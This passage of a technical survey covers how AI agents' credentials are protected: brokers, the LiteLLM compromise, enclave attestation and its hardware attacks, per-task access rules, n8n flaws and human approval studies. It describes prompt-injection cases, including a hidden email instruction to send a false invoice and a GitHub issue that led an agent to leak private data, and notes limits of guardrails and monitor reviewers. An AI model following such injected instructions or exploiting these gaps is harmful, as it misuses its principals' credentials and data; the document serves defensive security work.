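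The design also lets the agent reach GitHub directly if the sidecar can, because Kubernetes normally applies network rules to a whole pod, the group of containers that run together, and the agent and its sidecar share one. The agent has none of the company's keys to use on GitHub, but it could use a key that an attacker supplied. Running the broker in a separate pod would let the operator block the agent's direct access.

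### The LiteLLM compromise

A broker is an attractive target for attackers, like any central store of credentials. Hartman rates a compromise of the component that holds the secrets as critical, and uses an attack on LiteLLM as his main example. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests to many model providers, often with a stored key for each. It is also a Python library that other programs include.

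On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links them to a campaign that began five days earlier with the compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), trace the malicious releases to Trivy. LiteLLM's build system always fetched the latest version of the scanner, ran every step in one shared environment, and kept long-lived publishing credentials in environment variables. The compromised scanner could therefore read credentials it did not need. LiteLLM has since begun moving to separate environments and short-lived publishing credentials.

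The malicious code collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, environment variables, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Where it found a Kubernetes token, it also tried to read every secret in the cluster. The research company that first reported the code to PyPI had received that version as a dependency of an MCP plugin in the code editor Cursor, without choosing to install it, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). An engineer noticed because a bug in the malicious code crashed the machine.

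LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI imposed the quarantine, so its figure is probably more reliable. LiteLLM's advice covers anyone who installed the package without a fixed version between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC. There were probably fewer affected machines than downloads, since build servers often install the same package many times a day.

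The attack is weaker evidence about brokers than Hartman implies. It did not affect LiteLLM's hosted service, or the official container image for the gateway, which was safe because it used fixed versions of its dependencies. The victims were people who installed the Python package, whether or not they used it as a gateway. Hartman also repeats an estimate that the wider campaign took over 300 GB of credentials belonging to about 500,000 corporate identities. Neither LiteLLM nor PyPI gives a comparable figure for this attack.

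A flaw in LiteLLM's gateway, which attackers exploited a month later, is a better example of the risk. The code that checked callers' keys built a database query unsafely. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), someone with no account could read the gateway's database and possibly reach the credentials it managed. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) reports that attackers began using the flaw within days of its disclosure. Keeping the master key outside the database, as in the earlier KMS arrangements, would help if the attacker could do no more than read the database.

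The company's notice about this flaw, Dholakia and Jaffer's *Security Update*, lists versions 1.81.16 through 1.83.6 as affected. That range includes 1.82.6, which LiteLLM had recommended as safe after the March attack. An operator who pinned that version in March and never updated it would have avoided the malicious code but kept the flaw. PyPI recommends waiting a few days before installing new releases and using a scanner that lets urgent security fixes through sooner.

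A broker's code can also fail without an attacker's help. In *Never Give an AI Agent a Credential*, Bhinder (2026) warns that a bug in a broker can leak a key, insert the wrong one or let through requests it should block. Bhinder had an AI agent write code to add support for HashiCorp's Vault to Agent Vault. Separate review agents found that the new code accepted a login token at startup without checking that the token worked.

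The operator can reduce the damage by giving each group of agents its own broker with only the keys that group needs. Hartman adds that the component holding the secrets should have no shell access and few network connections, and should erase each secret immediately after using it.

### An acceptance test with a dummy secret

An operator can check most of these conditions before giving a broker any real keys. The test below extends the controls that Kenney and colleagues used, and its check on replaced secrets comes from Bhinder's demonstration.

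The dummy secret should be a long random string that grants access to nothing. The tester also needs two small web servers, A and B, that record every request they receive. Server A accepts requests that contain the dummy secret in one header. The network should allow the broker to reach both servers, but the broker should have a rule only for server A.

| Test | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|
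| The agent calls server A with the placeholder | Server A receives the dummy secret in the right header and accepts the call |
| The agent calls server B with the placeholder | Server B doesn't receive the dummy secret |
| The agent puts the placeholder in the body of a request to server A | The body doesn't contain the dummy secret when it arrives |
| Server A redirects a call to server B | Server B doesn't receive the dummy secret |
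| Server A repeats the request's headers in a normal response, then in an error | The agent receives both without the dummy secret |
| The agent calls server A with the proxy setting turned off | The connection fails |
| A machine that isn't running an agent calls the broker | The broker refuses |
| The tester stops the broker, and the agent calls server A | The call fails, and server A receives nothing |
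| The tester replaces the dummy secret in the store | Later calls carry the new value and not the old one |

A broker that never inserts a secret would pass most of the other tests, so their results are of little use unless the first test passes.

Afterward, the tester should search for the dummy secret in the agent's environment variables, files, transcripts and logs, and then in the broker's logs. As with the inventory, the search should not put the secret into the agent's session.

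When the company moves its real keys, it should make one read-only call to each service through the broker to catch any mistake like the one with FRED. The company should then revoke the old billing and model provider keys and give the broker new ones, because copies of the old keys may remain in the agent's files and transcripts.

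## Releasing keys only to verified hardware enclaves

The company's broker decrypts the billing key into its memory, where an intruder or a dishonest administrator who controls the server can read it. Keeping the master key in a KMS doesn't prevent this, because either one can use the broker's login.

Running the broker in an enclave prevents the rest of the server from reading the broker's memory. The KMS can also refuse to decrypt unless it receives signed evidence that the request comes from an enclave running the expected code, which stops an intruder who has only the login from decrypting anything.

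### One release, step by step

AWS's Nitro Enclaves are a convenient example because AWS KMS can check the evidence itself. A Nitro Enclave is an isolated virtual machine that runs alongside an ordinary cloud server, called its parent. It has no persistent storage and can communicate only through a local channel to the parent, as Gonzalez explains in *Validating attestation documents produced by AWS Nitro Enclaves*.

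A developer builds an enclave image, a file containing the broker, its libraries and a Linux kernel. The build tool prints a hash of the image, which AWS calls a measurement. An administrator adds this hash to the master key's policy as a condition for decryption. The encrypted billing key and its encrypted data key can stay on the parent's disk.

The release then works as follows, according to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* and related documentation:

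1. The parent starts the enclave, and AWS's hypervisor measures the image.
2. The broker creates a key pair inside the enclave and requests an attestation document that includes the public key.
3. The hypervisor returns a signed document containing the measurement, the time and the public key.
4. The broker sends the document and the encrypted data key to the KMS. The request goes through a proxy on the parent, because the enclave has no network connection of its own.
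5. The KMS checks the document's signature, the broker's login and the measurement.
6. If all three are acceptable, the KMS decrypts the data key, encrypts it to the enclave's public key and returns the result.
7. The broker decrypts the data key with its private key, then uses the data key to decrypt the billing key.

The parent stores Encrypt(*m*, *d*), which is the data key *d* encrypted under the master key *m*. Let *p* be the enclave's public key, *h* the measurement in the document and *h\** the measurement in the policy. The KMS returns Encrypt(*p*, *d*) if *h* = *h\** and refuses otherwise. The parent passes Encrypt(*p*, *d*) to the enclave but can't read *d*, because the matching private key never leaves the enclave.

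The public key must be inside the signed document, because if the broker sent it separately, someone on the parent could substitute their own key and read the answer. AWS says that the KMS uses the document's signature to establish where the public key came from, and that customers can't sign these documents with their own certificates. The response's usual plaintext field is empty. AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* says that if the policy requires a measurement, the KMS denies any request without a valid document, and that AWS's audit log records the measurement.

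### The missing challenge

Many attestation systems require the signed document to include a fresh challenge, or nonce, from the key service, so that nobody can reuse an old document. Nitro documents have a field for a nonce, but AWS's KMS doesn't use it. AWS's *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document* (2025) confirms this for a related product that attests ordinary virtual machines.

Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026), a review by a company that sells security audits, explains that the KMS checks the document's timestamp instead and accepts documents up to five minutes old. Nothing ties a document to a particular request, so someone who controls the parent and sees a document can attach it to other requests until it is five minutes old. They can't read the responses, but they might confuse the broker by giving it the response to a request it didn't make.

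The broker can prevent most of this by opening its encrypted connection to the KMS from inside the enclave, with Amazon's certificate built into the image. The parent then can't see or change the requests. Trail of Bits also recommends building the master key's full identifier into the image, so nobody can direct the broker to a different key, and using an encryption context that the enclave itself chooses.

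A company that uses another key service has to write its own checks, and AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* describes them. Gonzalez notes that the certificates behind Nitro documents expire after three hours. A service that checks only the signature and the certificate's expiry date could therefore accept a document nearly three hours old. The service should also require a nonce.

### When one line of code changes

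If a developer changes one line of the broker's code and rebuilds the image, the measurement changes and the KMS does not release the key. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tested this kind of change on Nitro Enclaves by modifying a line of a safety program and checking the resulting attestation document ten times. The measurement was wrong every time, as expected from a hash.

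The KMS can't distinguish a malicious change from a security fix, so the administrator has to change the policy for every update to the broker, its libraries or the kernel. The administrator can add the new measurement alongside the old one, start the new enclave, confirm that it can decrypt, and then stop the old enclave and remove its measurement. If the old measurement stays in the policy, someone who controls the parent can start the old version, with whatever flaw the update fixed, and it will still receive the key.

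AWS provides six measurements, and a policy can require any combination of them:

| AWS's name | What it covers | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| PCR0 | The enclave image | Any change to the image's contents |
| PCR1 | The Linux kernel and startup code | A kernel update |
| PCR2 | The applications | An update to the broker or its libraries |
| PCR3 | The parent's AWS role | Starting the enclave on a server with a different role |
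| PCR4 | The parent's instance ID | Moving the enclave to another server |
| PCR8 | The certificate used to sign the image | Signing with a different certificate |

A policy based on PCR8 accepts any image that the company has signed, so routine updates don't require a policy change. AWS recommends combining PCR8 with PCR3, which stops someone from running the company's signed image on a server with a different role. Trail of Bits generally prefers PCR0 because it ties the key to specific code, but accepts PCR8 as an alternative, partly because fewer people then need permission to edit the policy.

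With PCR8, however, an old signed version with a known flaw can still get the billing key, and anyone who steals the signing key can sign their own broker. The company would have to protect the signing key as carefully as the master key. PCR0 is probably better for a broker that changes a few times a year, and PCR8 for one that changes every day.

AWS sets every measurement to zeros when an enclave runs in debug mode. A debug enclave therefore can't get the key, unless a developer has put the zeros in the policy for a test and left them there.

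### Gaps in the key policy

A policy can contain the right measurement and still let people decrypt without an enclave. In an example from Trail of Bits, one statement gives the AWS account full control of the key, and another lets the enclave's role decrypt if PCR0 matches. The account's administrators can still give any role permission to decrypt, so access isn't limited to the root user and the enclave. The PCR0 condition restricts only the statement that contains it.

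The company can check for this by trying to decrypt the data key from outside the enclave with each role its staff and servers use. Every attempt should fail.

The KMS can't require attestation for its Encrypt operation, so someone who can encrypt under the master key and change files on the parent could replace the stored billing key with a key to their own account. The broker would then send the company's invoices to that account. Trail of Bits recommends removing permission to encrypt after the initial setup.

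Anyone who can edit the key policy can remove the measurement from it. The company could forbid all further changes to the policy, but if the policy checks PCR0, the company then couldn't update the broker. The key's owner could also get around this restriction by asking AWS support to restore the default policy. This matters most when a vendor promises its customers that not even its own staff can read their secrets. Customers can verify the enclave's code, but Trail of Bits knows of no public log that would show them a later change to the key policy.

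AWS's documentation also directs developers to its software kit for calling the KMS from an enclave. Trail of Bits advises against the kit's C version because it found flaws that an attacker on the parent could use to break into the enclave.

### Six platforms, and what Nitro leaves to AWS

A Nitro Enclave can protect the billing key from the company's own administrators and from an intruder on the parent instance, but the company still has to trust AWS, which runs the hypervisor that isolates the enclave, signs the attestation document and operates the KMS that checks it. To keep a secret from the cloud provider, the company needs a key service that the provider doesn't control and evidence signed with a key from the processor's manufacturer.

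Forough and colleagues of Imperial College London compare six hardware platforms in their survey:

| Platform | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Selected parts of an application |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine |
| Arm TrustZone | A "secure world" beside the main operating system, mostly on phones and other small devices |
| Arm CCA | A virtual machine, on newer Arm processors |
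| Nvidia H100 confidential computing | Memory and computation on a graphics processor (GPU) |

SGX leaves the least code to trust, but developers have to divide their application into protected and unprotected parts. TDX and SEV-SNP can run an existing service with few changes, but its whole operating system has to be trusted. None of the processor-based platforms protects data in GPU memory, so a company that runs its own model also needs something like Nvidia's system.

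Forough and colleagues conclude that several of these technologies seem mature enough for targeted uses, but no established framework yet combines them to protect an agent from end to end. An agent might run in one enclave, keep its memory in a database elsewhere and pass part of a task to another company's agent. Verifying the first enclave does not verify the database or the other agent. The survey lists attestation for such chains as an open problem. Much of the research it draws on concerns single calls to a model, without tools or lasting memory.

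The survey also cites an industry poll of more than 600 technology leaders, in which 75% said their organizations were adopting confidential computing. Only 18% had it in production, and the other 57% were running pilots or tests.

### Choosing what goes inside

An operator can put only the decrypting component, the broker, or the whole agent in an enclave. Putting more code in the enclave means there is more code to trust and more updates to approve.

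| | Decrypting component | Broker | Whole agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code to trust | A small program that decrypts or signs | Also web and encryption libraries, and the broker's rules | Also the agent's software, tools and packages |
| New measurements | Rarely | With each broker or library update | With almost every change to the agent |
| What an intruder on the parent can get | Any API key that leaves the enclave | No stored keys, but perhaps the use of them | No stored keys or agent memory, but perhaps the use of the keys |
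| What stays outside | The broker and the agent | The agent and its model | Outside services, and usually the model |

A decrypting component works well for private keys used only for signing, such as the GitHub App key described earlier, which could stay in the enclave permanently. It does little to protect the billing key, because the enclave would have to give the plaintext to an ordinary broker, where an intruder could read it.

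Putting the broker inside the enclave solves this if the encrypted connection to the billing service also starts there, so that the parent carries only ciphertext. The broker's rules also need protection, because if the broker loaded them from an unprotected file on the parent, an intruder could add a rule that sent the billing key to their own server. The company can build the rules into the image, or sign them and have the broker check the signature.

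An intruder on the parent might still steal an agent's login to the broker and make calls with it. If they exploit a flaw in the running broker, as attackers did with LiteLLM's gateway, they may be able to read the keys from inside. The measurement would still be correct, because it covers only the code the hypervisor loaded at launch.

Putting the whole agent inside the enclave also hides its working memory, including conversations and tool results, from the host. AWS says KMS can also accept attestation from ordinary virtual machines through NitroTPM, so the agent doesn't have to fit into a Nitro Enclave. If the agent calls an outside model, though, the model's provider still receives the conversation.

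Measurements are less informative for a whole agent. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a guide by employees of a confidential computing company, says that the typical launch measurement excludes anything the machine loads after startup, such as programs from a disk or downloads from the internet. A coding agent that installs packages will soon run code that no one has measured.

The agent and the keys also shouldn't share an enclave. An enclave isolates its contents from the host, but it doesn't isolate the programs inside from each other. A malicious package installed by the agent could read a billing key held in the same enclave, but not one held by an ordinary broker on another machine. An operator who wants to protect both the agent and the keys should run the agent and the broker in separate enclaves.

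In a test by Jin, Duan and colleagues, an agent and its safety checks took 25% to 38% longer in a Nitro Enclave than on an ordinary server, although response times varied widely between runs. They ran the enclave on a server that cost $0.192 an hour, while a small server that could run the agent without an enclave cost $0.0104 an hour. The added cost would be much smaller for a company that already used a large server.

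An enclave is probably not worth the trouble for the company with two keys, because its administrators could most likely get new keys from the billing service anyway. A vendor whose broker stores credentials for thousands of customers has a much stronger reason to put the broker in an enclave, because one dishonest administrator could otherwise read every credential.

### An injected instruction inside the enclave

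Suppose the billing agent runs in one enclave and the broker in another, and an email contains hidden instructions to send a false invoice. The email doesn't alter the agent's code, so both enclaves' measurements stay correct. If the model follows the instructions, the agent makes a normal request, the broker adds the key and the billing service sends the invoice, even though every hardware protection has worked.

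Attestation shows which code started, but not whether that code is secure or the agent's decisions are sound. Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as an identity and point out that a backdoored image also has a valid identity.

One could try to narrow the gap by attesting a program that checks the agent. Jin, Duan and colleagues built a system called proof-of-guardrail to do this. A guardrail is a program that screens an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls for unsafe content. Users of someone else's agent normally have to trust the developer's claim that one is running.

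In their design, the enclave starts with a public program that contains the guardrail, and the hypervisor measures that program. The program then loads the developer's private agent and controls what goes in and out. For each response, the enclave produces a signed document with the program's measurement and a hash of the user's message and the response. The user can compare the measurement with the published code without seeing the agent. Besides the changed line of code, the researchers tried altering the document and the response, and the checks detected all 100 attempts of each kind.

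These tests show that the proof is hard to forge, but Llama Guard 3, one of the two guardrails the researchers used, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in their data. A user would have received an equally valid proof for the 46% it missed. A malicious developer can also practice getting around the guardrail because it is public. The paper warns that proof-of-guardrail "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety".

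The proof also covers less than a user might expect. Llama Guard and the agent's model ran on outside services, so the enclave could prove that it had called them but not what they did with the request. The measurement doesn't include the developer's agent either. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it might bypass the guardrail. To prevent this, the researchers suggest letting developers supply only text such as prompts, which would rule out many useful agents.

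An operator could release keys only to an enclave whose image contains both the broker and a guardrail. This would stop someone from quietly removing the guardrail, but the operator would still need to limit what the agent can do with the billing key.

### TEE.fail

Secure key release also depends on the secrecy of the key that signs the evidence. A thief who had this key could sign evidence for an enclave that didn't exist, giving the right measurement and the thief's own public key. The key service would accept the evidence and return the data key in a form the thief could decrypt. The thief wouldn't need access to the machine running the real enclave.

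In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced *TEE.fail*, an attack on the memory of current Intel and AMD servers. It requires physical access and equipment costing under $1,000. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying they extracted cryptographic keys from both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. In some cases these included attestation keys from fully updated machines that still passed the vendor's trustworthiness checks.

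Shen and Qin (2026) write in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that the attack extracted a key that underlies attestation on Intel TDX. On AMD, they say, it defeated a feature that stops the host from learning secrets by watching encrypted memory. Both results are serious for stored secrets, but someone with the Intel key could also impersonate enclaves they had never accessed.

Intel and AMD both replied that physical attacks are out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the researchers had extended their work to 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6. Intel (2025) had already acknowledged that two earlier attacks, on servers with an older type of memory, could expose SGX attestation keys. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD does not plan to provide mitigations.

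The vendors had excluded physical attacks before TEE.fail, so their replies are consistent. But with that exclusion, buyers may get much less protection than they think they are paying for. Asad and colleagues explain that SEV-SNP is designed on the assumption that the company running the hypervisor is an adversary but whoever physically hosts the machine can be trusted. In most clouds these are the same company. The hardware can still protect secrets from a remote intruder or an administrator with only software access, but not from a technician who can open the server while it is running.

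AMD has since fixed some other physical attacks that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware from December 2025 that addresses a way to run unauthorized code on the processor's security chip. AMD has also added a startup check for memory modules that misreport their size, and the attestation report includes the result. These attacks differ from TEE.fail, but the fixes suggest that AMD's position on physical attacks is less firm than its replies imply.

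### The root seed of AMD's first SEV-SNP processors

In May 2026, Shen and Qin published a software-only attack, requiring no physical access, on Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. Each processor contains a secret root seed, from which it derives a different attestation key for each firmware version. This is meant to prevent someone who compromises old firmware from signing reports as newer firmware. Shen and Qin recovered the root seed, which let them forge reports for any firmware version.

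AMD's public response, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, calls the first stage of the attack a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and says it isn't possible on later firmware. Shen and Qin print AMD's reply about the seed extraction, dated 29 April 2026. It says an internal expert saw no need for action because an attacker has to carry out the earlier attack first.

This reply is reassuring only if the host keeps its firmware up to date. SEV-SNP is meant to protect customers from a malicious host, and Shen and Qin assume that such a host can install older firmware. A customer would normally see the old version in the attestation report, but a host with the root seed can forge the report. The firmware update still helps an honest cloud provider if an intruder can only partly control its systems.

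An ordinary firmware flaw is easier to recover from than an extracted seed. When researchers found that some AMD processors would accept malicious low-level code, AMD released a fix and made it visible in the attestation report, so customers could refuse to release keys to machines without it. That doesn't work for a Milan processor whose seed someone has extracted, because its report is no longer trustworthy. Updating the firmware doesn't change the chip's seed, so the safest course is to stop releasing keys to that processor.

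### Questions for a buyer

An attestation report can prove that a processor is genuine, but not where it is or who can physically reach it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that this makes cloud attestation insufficient. According to the post, Google Cloud's attestation for TDX and SEV-SNP had no real endorsement from Google as the operator. One response, Proof of Cloud, uses witnesses to vouch for machines. A buyer should find out who owns the servers, who can open them and whether the contract allows the provider to move the work elsewhere. Services that let anyone contribute a machine are the riskiest, because the owner can attack their own hardware in private.

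A buyer needs to know which processor generation the service will use, as well as whether it uses SEV-SNP or TDX. A buyer worried about a malicious host should exclude AMD's Milan processors and have the key service reject attestation reports from them, since the provider might otherwise substitute an older server. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists the action needed for each disclosed flaw, by product family. The buyer should also set a minimum firmware version and require the fixes that appear in attestation reports.

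If the vendor checks the attestation of its own enclaves, the customer still has to trust the vendor. To check independently, the customer needs the source code and a reproducible build, which produces exactly the same image each time. Otherwise the customer can't connect the measurement to the code. Asad and colleagues add that the checker should keep its own copy of AMD's root certificate, confirm that debug mode is off, and verify the nonce or public key in the report. A valid signature proves at most that the report came from genuine hardware, and the Milan attack shows that it doesn't always prove that.

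A company may not be able to withdraw trust from an enclave immediately. On AMD processors, a checker can consult a list of revoked certificates, but a stolen key's certificate appears there only after AMD learns of the theft and revokes it. AWS tells outside services to turn off revocation checks for Nitro attestation documents, whose certificates expire within three hours anyway. With AWS's KMS, the company can remove a measurement from the key policy, though Trail of Bits warns that changes take time to spread through AWS's systems. Replacing the master key isn't enough, because KMS can still decrypt data keys that the old master key protected.

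Removing the measurement also has no effect on an enclave that already has its data key. The company should practice stopping every enclave that runs the rejected code, and measure the time from the first warning until the last enclave stops.

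## Limiting what an agent may do with a secret it can use

An agent can misuse a secret to delete files, publish packages or move money, even if a broker keeps the secret hidden from it. Kenney and colleagues scored the risks that remained with their broker in place, and excessive permissions scored highest. The operator therefore has to decide what the agent may do with each secret, for whom and how often, and use something other than the agent to enforce those limits.

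### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The problem is much older than agents. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the company gave it permission to write files there. The compiler also let users choose a file for debugging output. One user chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

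The compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that identify a thing and grant permission to use it. The user would then have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to change the billing file wouldn't have had a capability for it.

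An agent with access to a payment key is in much the same position as the compiler, because it acts for an employee, with permissions from the company, on text that a customer wrote. A broker that holds many users' credentials and lets the caller name the one to use is also in much the same position.

Two principles from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) apply here. Least privilege means that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of saving the result of a check to improve speed, because the permission might later change.

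Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent as a whole. Hartman points out that an agent might need to write to Slack for one task and administer GitHub for the next. If it holds the permissions for all its tasks, it has more than it needs for any one of them, so it makes more sense to set permissions for each task.

### An access rule for one refund

In this invented example, an online shop's support agent can issue refunds through a broker that holds the payment service's key. Dana, an employee, starts the agent on ticket 4817, a customer's request for a refund on order 20331, which cost $64. The table sets out a rule for the refund and shows who could enforce each part. The payment service lets the shop restrict a key to refunds, but not to one order.

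| Part of the rule | Value | Payment service | Broker | KMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Dana | No; it sees only the shop's key | Yes, from Dana's login token | Only with a separate grant or login for each user |
| Agent | The support agent's current session | No | Yes, from the agent's workload identity | No; it sees only the broker |
| Task | Ticket 4817 | No | Yes, if it can query the ticket system | No |
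| Service | The payment service's API | Yes; other services don't accept the key | Yes | Partly; it can limit which stored keys the broker decrypts |
| Method | Create a refund | Yes | Yes | No |
| Resource | The payment for order 20331, back to the original card | No | Yes | No |
| Volume | One refund of up to $64, within a daily total of $1,000 for all the agent's refunds | Only that a refund can't exceed the payment | Yes, if it keeps a count | No |
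| Expiry | 30 minutes after Dana starts the task | Only if it issues short-lived tokens | Yes | Only by refusing later decryptions |

The broker should allow the call only if all eight parts match. The KMS can enforce much less because it never receives the refund request. It controls whether the broker can decrypt the payment key, but if the broker then keeps the key in memory, the broker can make the next call without the KMS.

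The broker's checks depend on information that the agent can't change. If the agent could tell the broker which ticket it was working on, a prompt injection could make it name a different one. The shop's software should register the task when Dana starts it, and the broker should get the order number and price from the shop's records.

In the CapSeal prototype by Jin and colleagues, the broker runs such checks in a sensible order. It first confirms that the session is valid and that the request isn't a repeat. It then checks whether the permission is revoked or expired and whether the agent has used up its quota. It checks the operator's policy and the details of the request last, and adds the key only if everything passes. The check for repeats matters for refunds, since a second copy of a valid request could pay the customer twice.

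The rule should also depend on what Dana herself may do. In Red Hat's demonstration, an agent can read finance and engineering files, while a user named Carol can read only human resources files. The agent and Carol have no folder in common, so the gateway refuses Carol's request without contacting AWS. This prevents Hardy's problem, because Carol can't use the agent to read files she couldn't open herself.

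### When the service's permissions are too broad

Red Hat recommends letting the outside service enforce as much of the rule as possible, because a mistake in the gateway then does less damage. AWS, GitHub and databases can do this through the narrow credentials described earlier. Slack's credentials don't allow such fine limits, so the gateway has to inspect each call and block any that break the rule.

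In Hartman's sample request, the agent asks to post in one Slack channel, `#engineering`, but the scope doesn't name a channel. If the broker issued a token with that scope and the agent called Slack directly, nothing would restrict the agent to `#engineering`. A proxy could still check the channel on every call, which is another reason to use one for services with coarse permissions.

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) showed how an agent with a broad GitHub token can leak private data. The company used GitHub's official MCP server to connect an agent to a demonstration account with several private repositories and a public one where anyone could post an issue. When the user asked the agent to look at the public repository's open issues, a prompt injection in one of them led the agent to copy private information into a pull request (a proposed code change) that anyone could read.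 The information included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

The attacker didn't need to see the token. The agent could reach private information because the server worked through the user's account, according to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*. Invariant Labs says the server's code wasn't at fault, so GitHub couldn't fix the problem with a patch alone. *Agent Authenticator* gives the root cause as a single token that covered every repository the user could reach.

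A token limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak, because GitHub would have blocked the agent from reading the others. Invariant Labs, which sells software for enforcing rules on agents, suggests allowing only one repository per session. This rule can work even with a broad token, but only if the software checks every call. The rule also blocks legitimate work that involves two repositories, and an agent working in one private repository could still leak its contents through another tool, such as email.

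### Using a credential that belongs to someone else

In 2026, several flaws in n8n let users make the platform use credentials they had no right to. MITRE's *CVE-2026-42226* (2026) describes one that affected shared workflows. A logged-in user could give n8n the identifier of another person's credential, and n8n decrypted the credential without checking whether the user had permission. Because the user could also choose where n8n sent the request, they could obtain the other person's API key. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the flaw on the day it was published.

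This closely resembles what happened at Tymshare. The user supplied a name, and n8n acted on it with its own authority. As with the earlier n8n flaws, encryption couldn't help. A decryption grant for each user, as in Posta's third arrangement, could have stopped it if the grant issuer had identified the user independently of n8n.

*CVE-2026-54307* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a similar flaw in n8n. The software only partly enforced its ownership checks, so anyone who could edit a shared workflow could refer to other people's credentials through some parts of the public API.

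Without obtaining a secret, any logged-in user could exploit the flaw in NVD's *CVE-2026-54305* to replace another user's stored tokens with tokens for an account that the attacker controlled. The victim's workflows would then run under the attacker's account and might send it company data. The attacker could also revoke the victim's tokens, which would break the workflows. An operator therefore has to check who may replace or revoke a credential as well as who may use it.

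A limit also has to apply to every operation that uses the secret. n8n lets owners restrict a credential to certain domains, but NVD's *CVE-2026-54304* records that one operation, which downloaded reports from the security rating service SecurityScorecard, bypassed the domain check and could send the token to an address outside the permitted list. n8n versions 1.123.55, 2.25.7 and 2.26.2 fix all four flaws.

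### Approval by a person

Some requests are too unusual for a fixed rule but may still be legitimate, such as a $400 refund to a loyal customer. Hartman's broker sorts requests into three tiers:

| Tier | Requests | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low-risk, already authorized and typical of the agent | Automatic, in under 10 milliseconds |
| 2 | Moderately risky or unusual | A person responds to a notification; by default, the broker refuses after five minutes without an answer |
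| 3 | High-risk, destructive or administrative | A person approves and proves their identity with a passkey or security key |

Requests go to the person responsible for the agent or the service, who is more likely to notice something odd than whoever is watching a general queue. A request's tier also has to depend on facts the agent doesn't control, because a compromised agent may try to make a risky request look like tier 1.

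As described earlier, the component that approves requests must ignore the agent's stated reason. A persuasive reason may still sway the human approver in tier 2, who sees it in the notification, although Hartman concludes that no risk remains once the component ignores it. It would be safer to leave the reason out of the notification, or at least to label it as the agent's unverified claim and put facts from the company's own records beside it.

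In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's messages, because the agent's explanations might persuade it to make a bad decision.

People may also stop reading requests, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. A better test, with 1,053 paid testers, replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. About 17% of testers refused when the command came early in a session,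 compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, although people who click through prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts.

Better prompts seem to help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. The researchers gave each group a different amount of information:

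| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

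Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the shortest prompt, so an operator couldn't reasonably use it for hundreds of requests a day.

Asking less often doesn't necessarily make people more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated agent. One group approved each action. Another first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but about 60% of the actions that went beyond the user's request went ahead, compared with about 40%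 with individual approval. The participants who wrote rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the excessive actions when asked. With an automatic reviewer, about 46% went ahead, which is no better than individual approval and differs from Anthropic's result.

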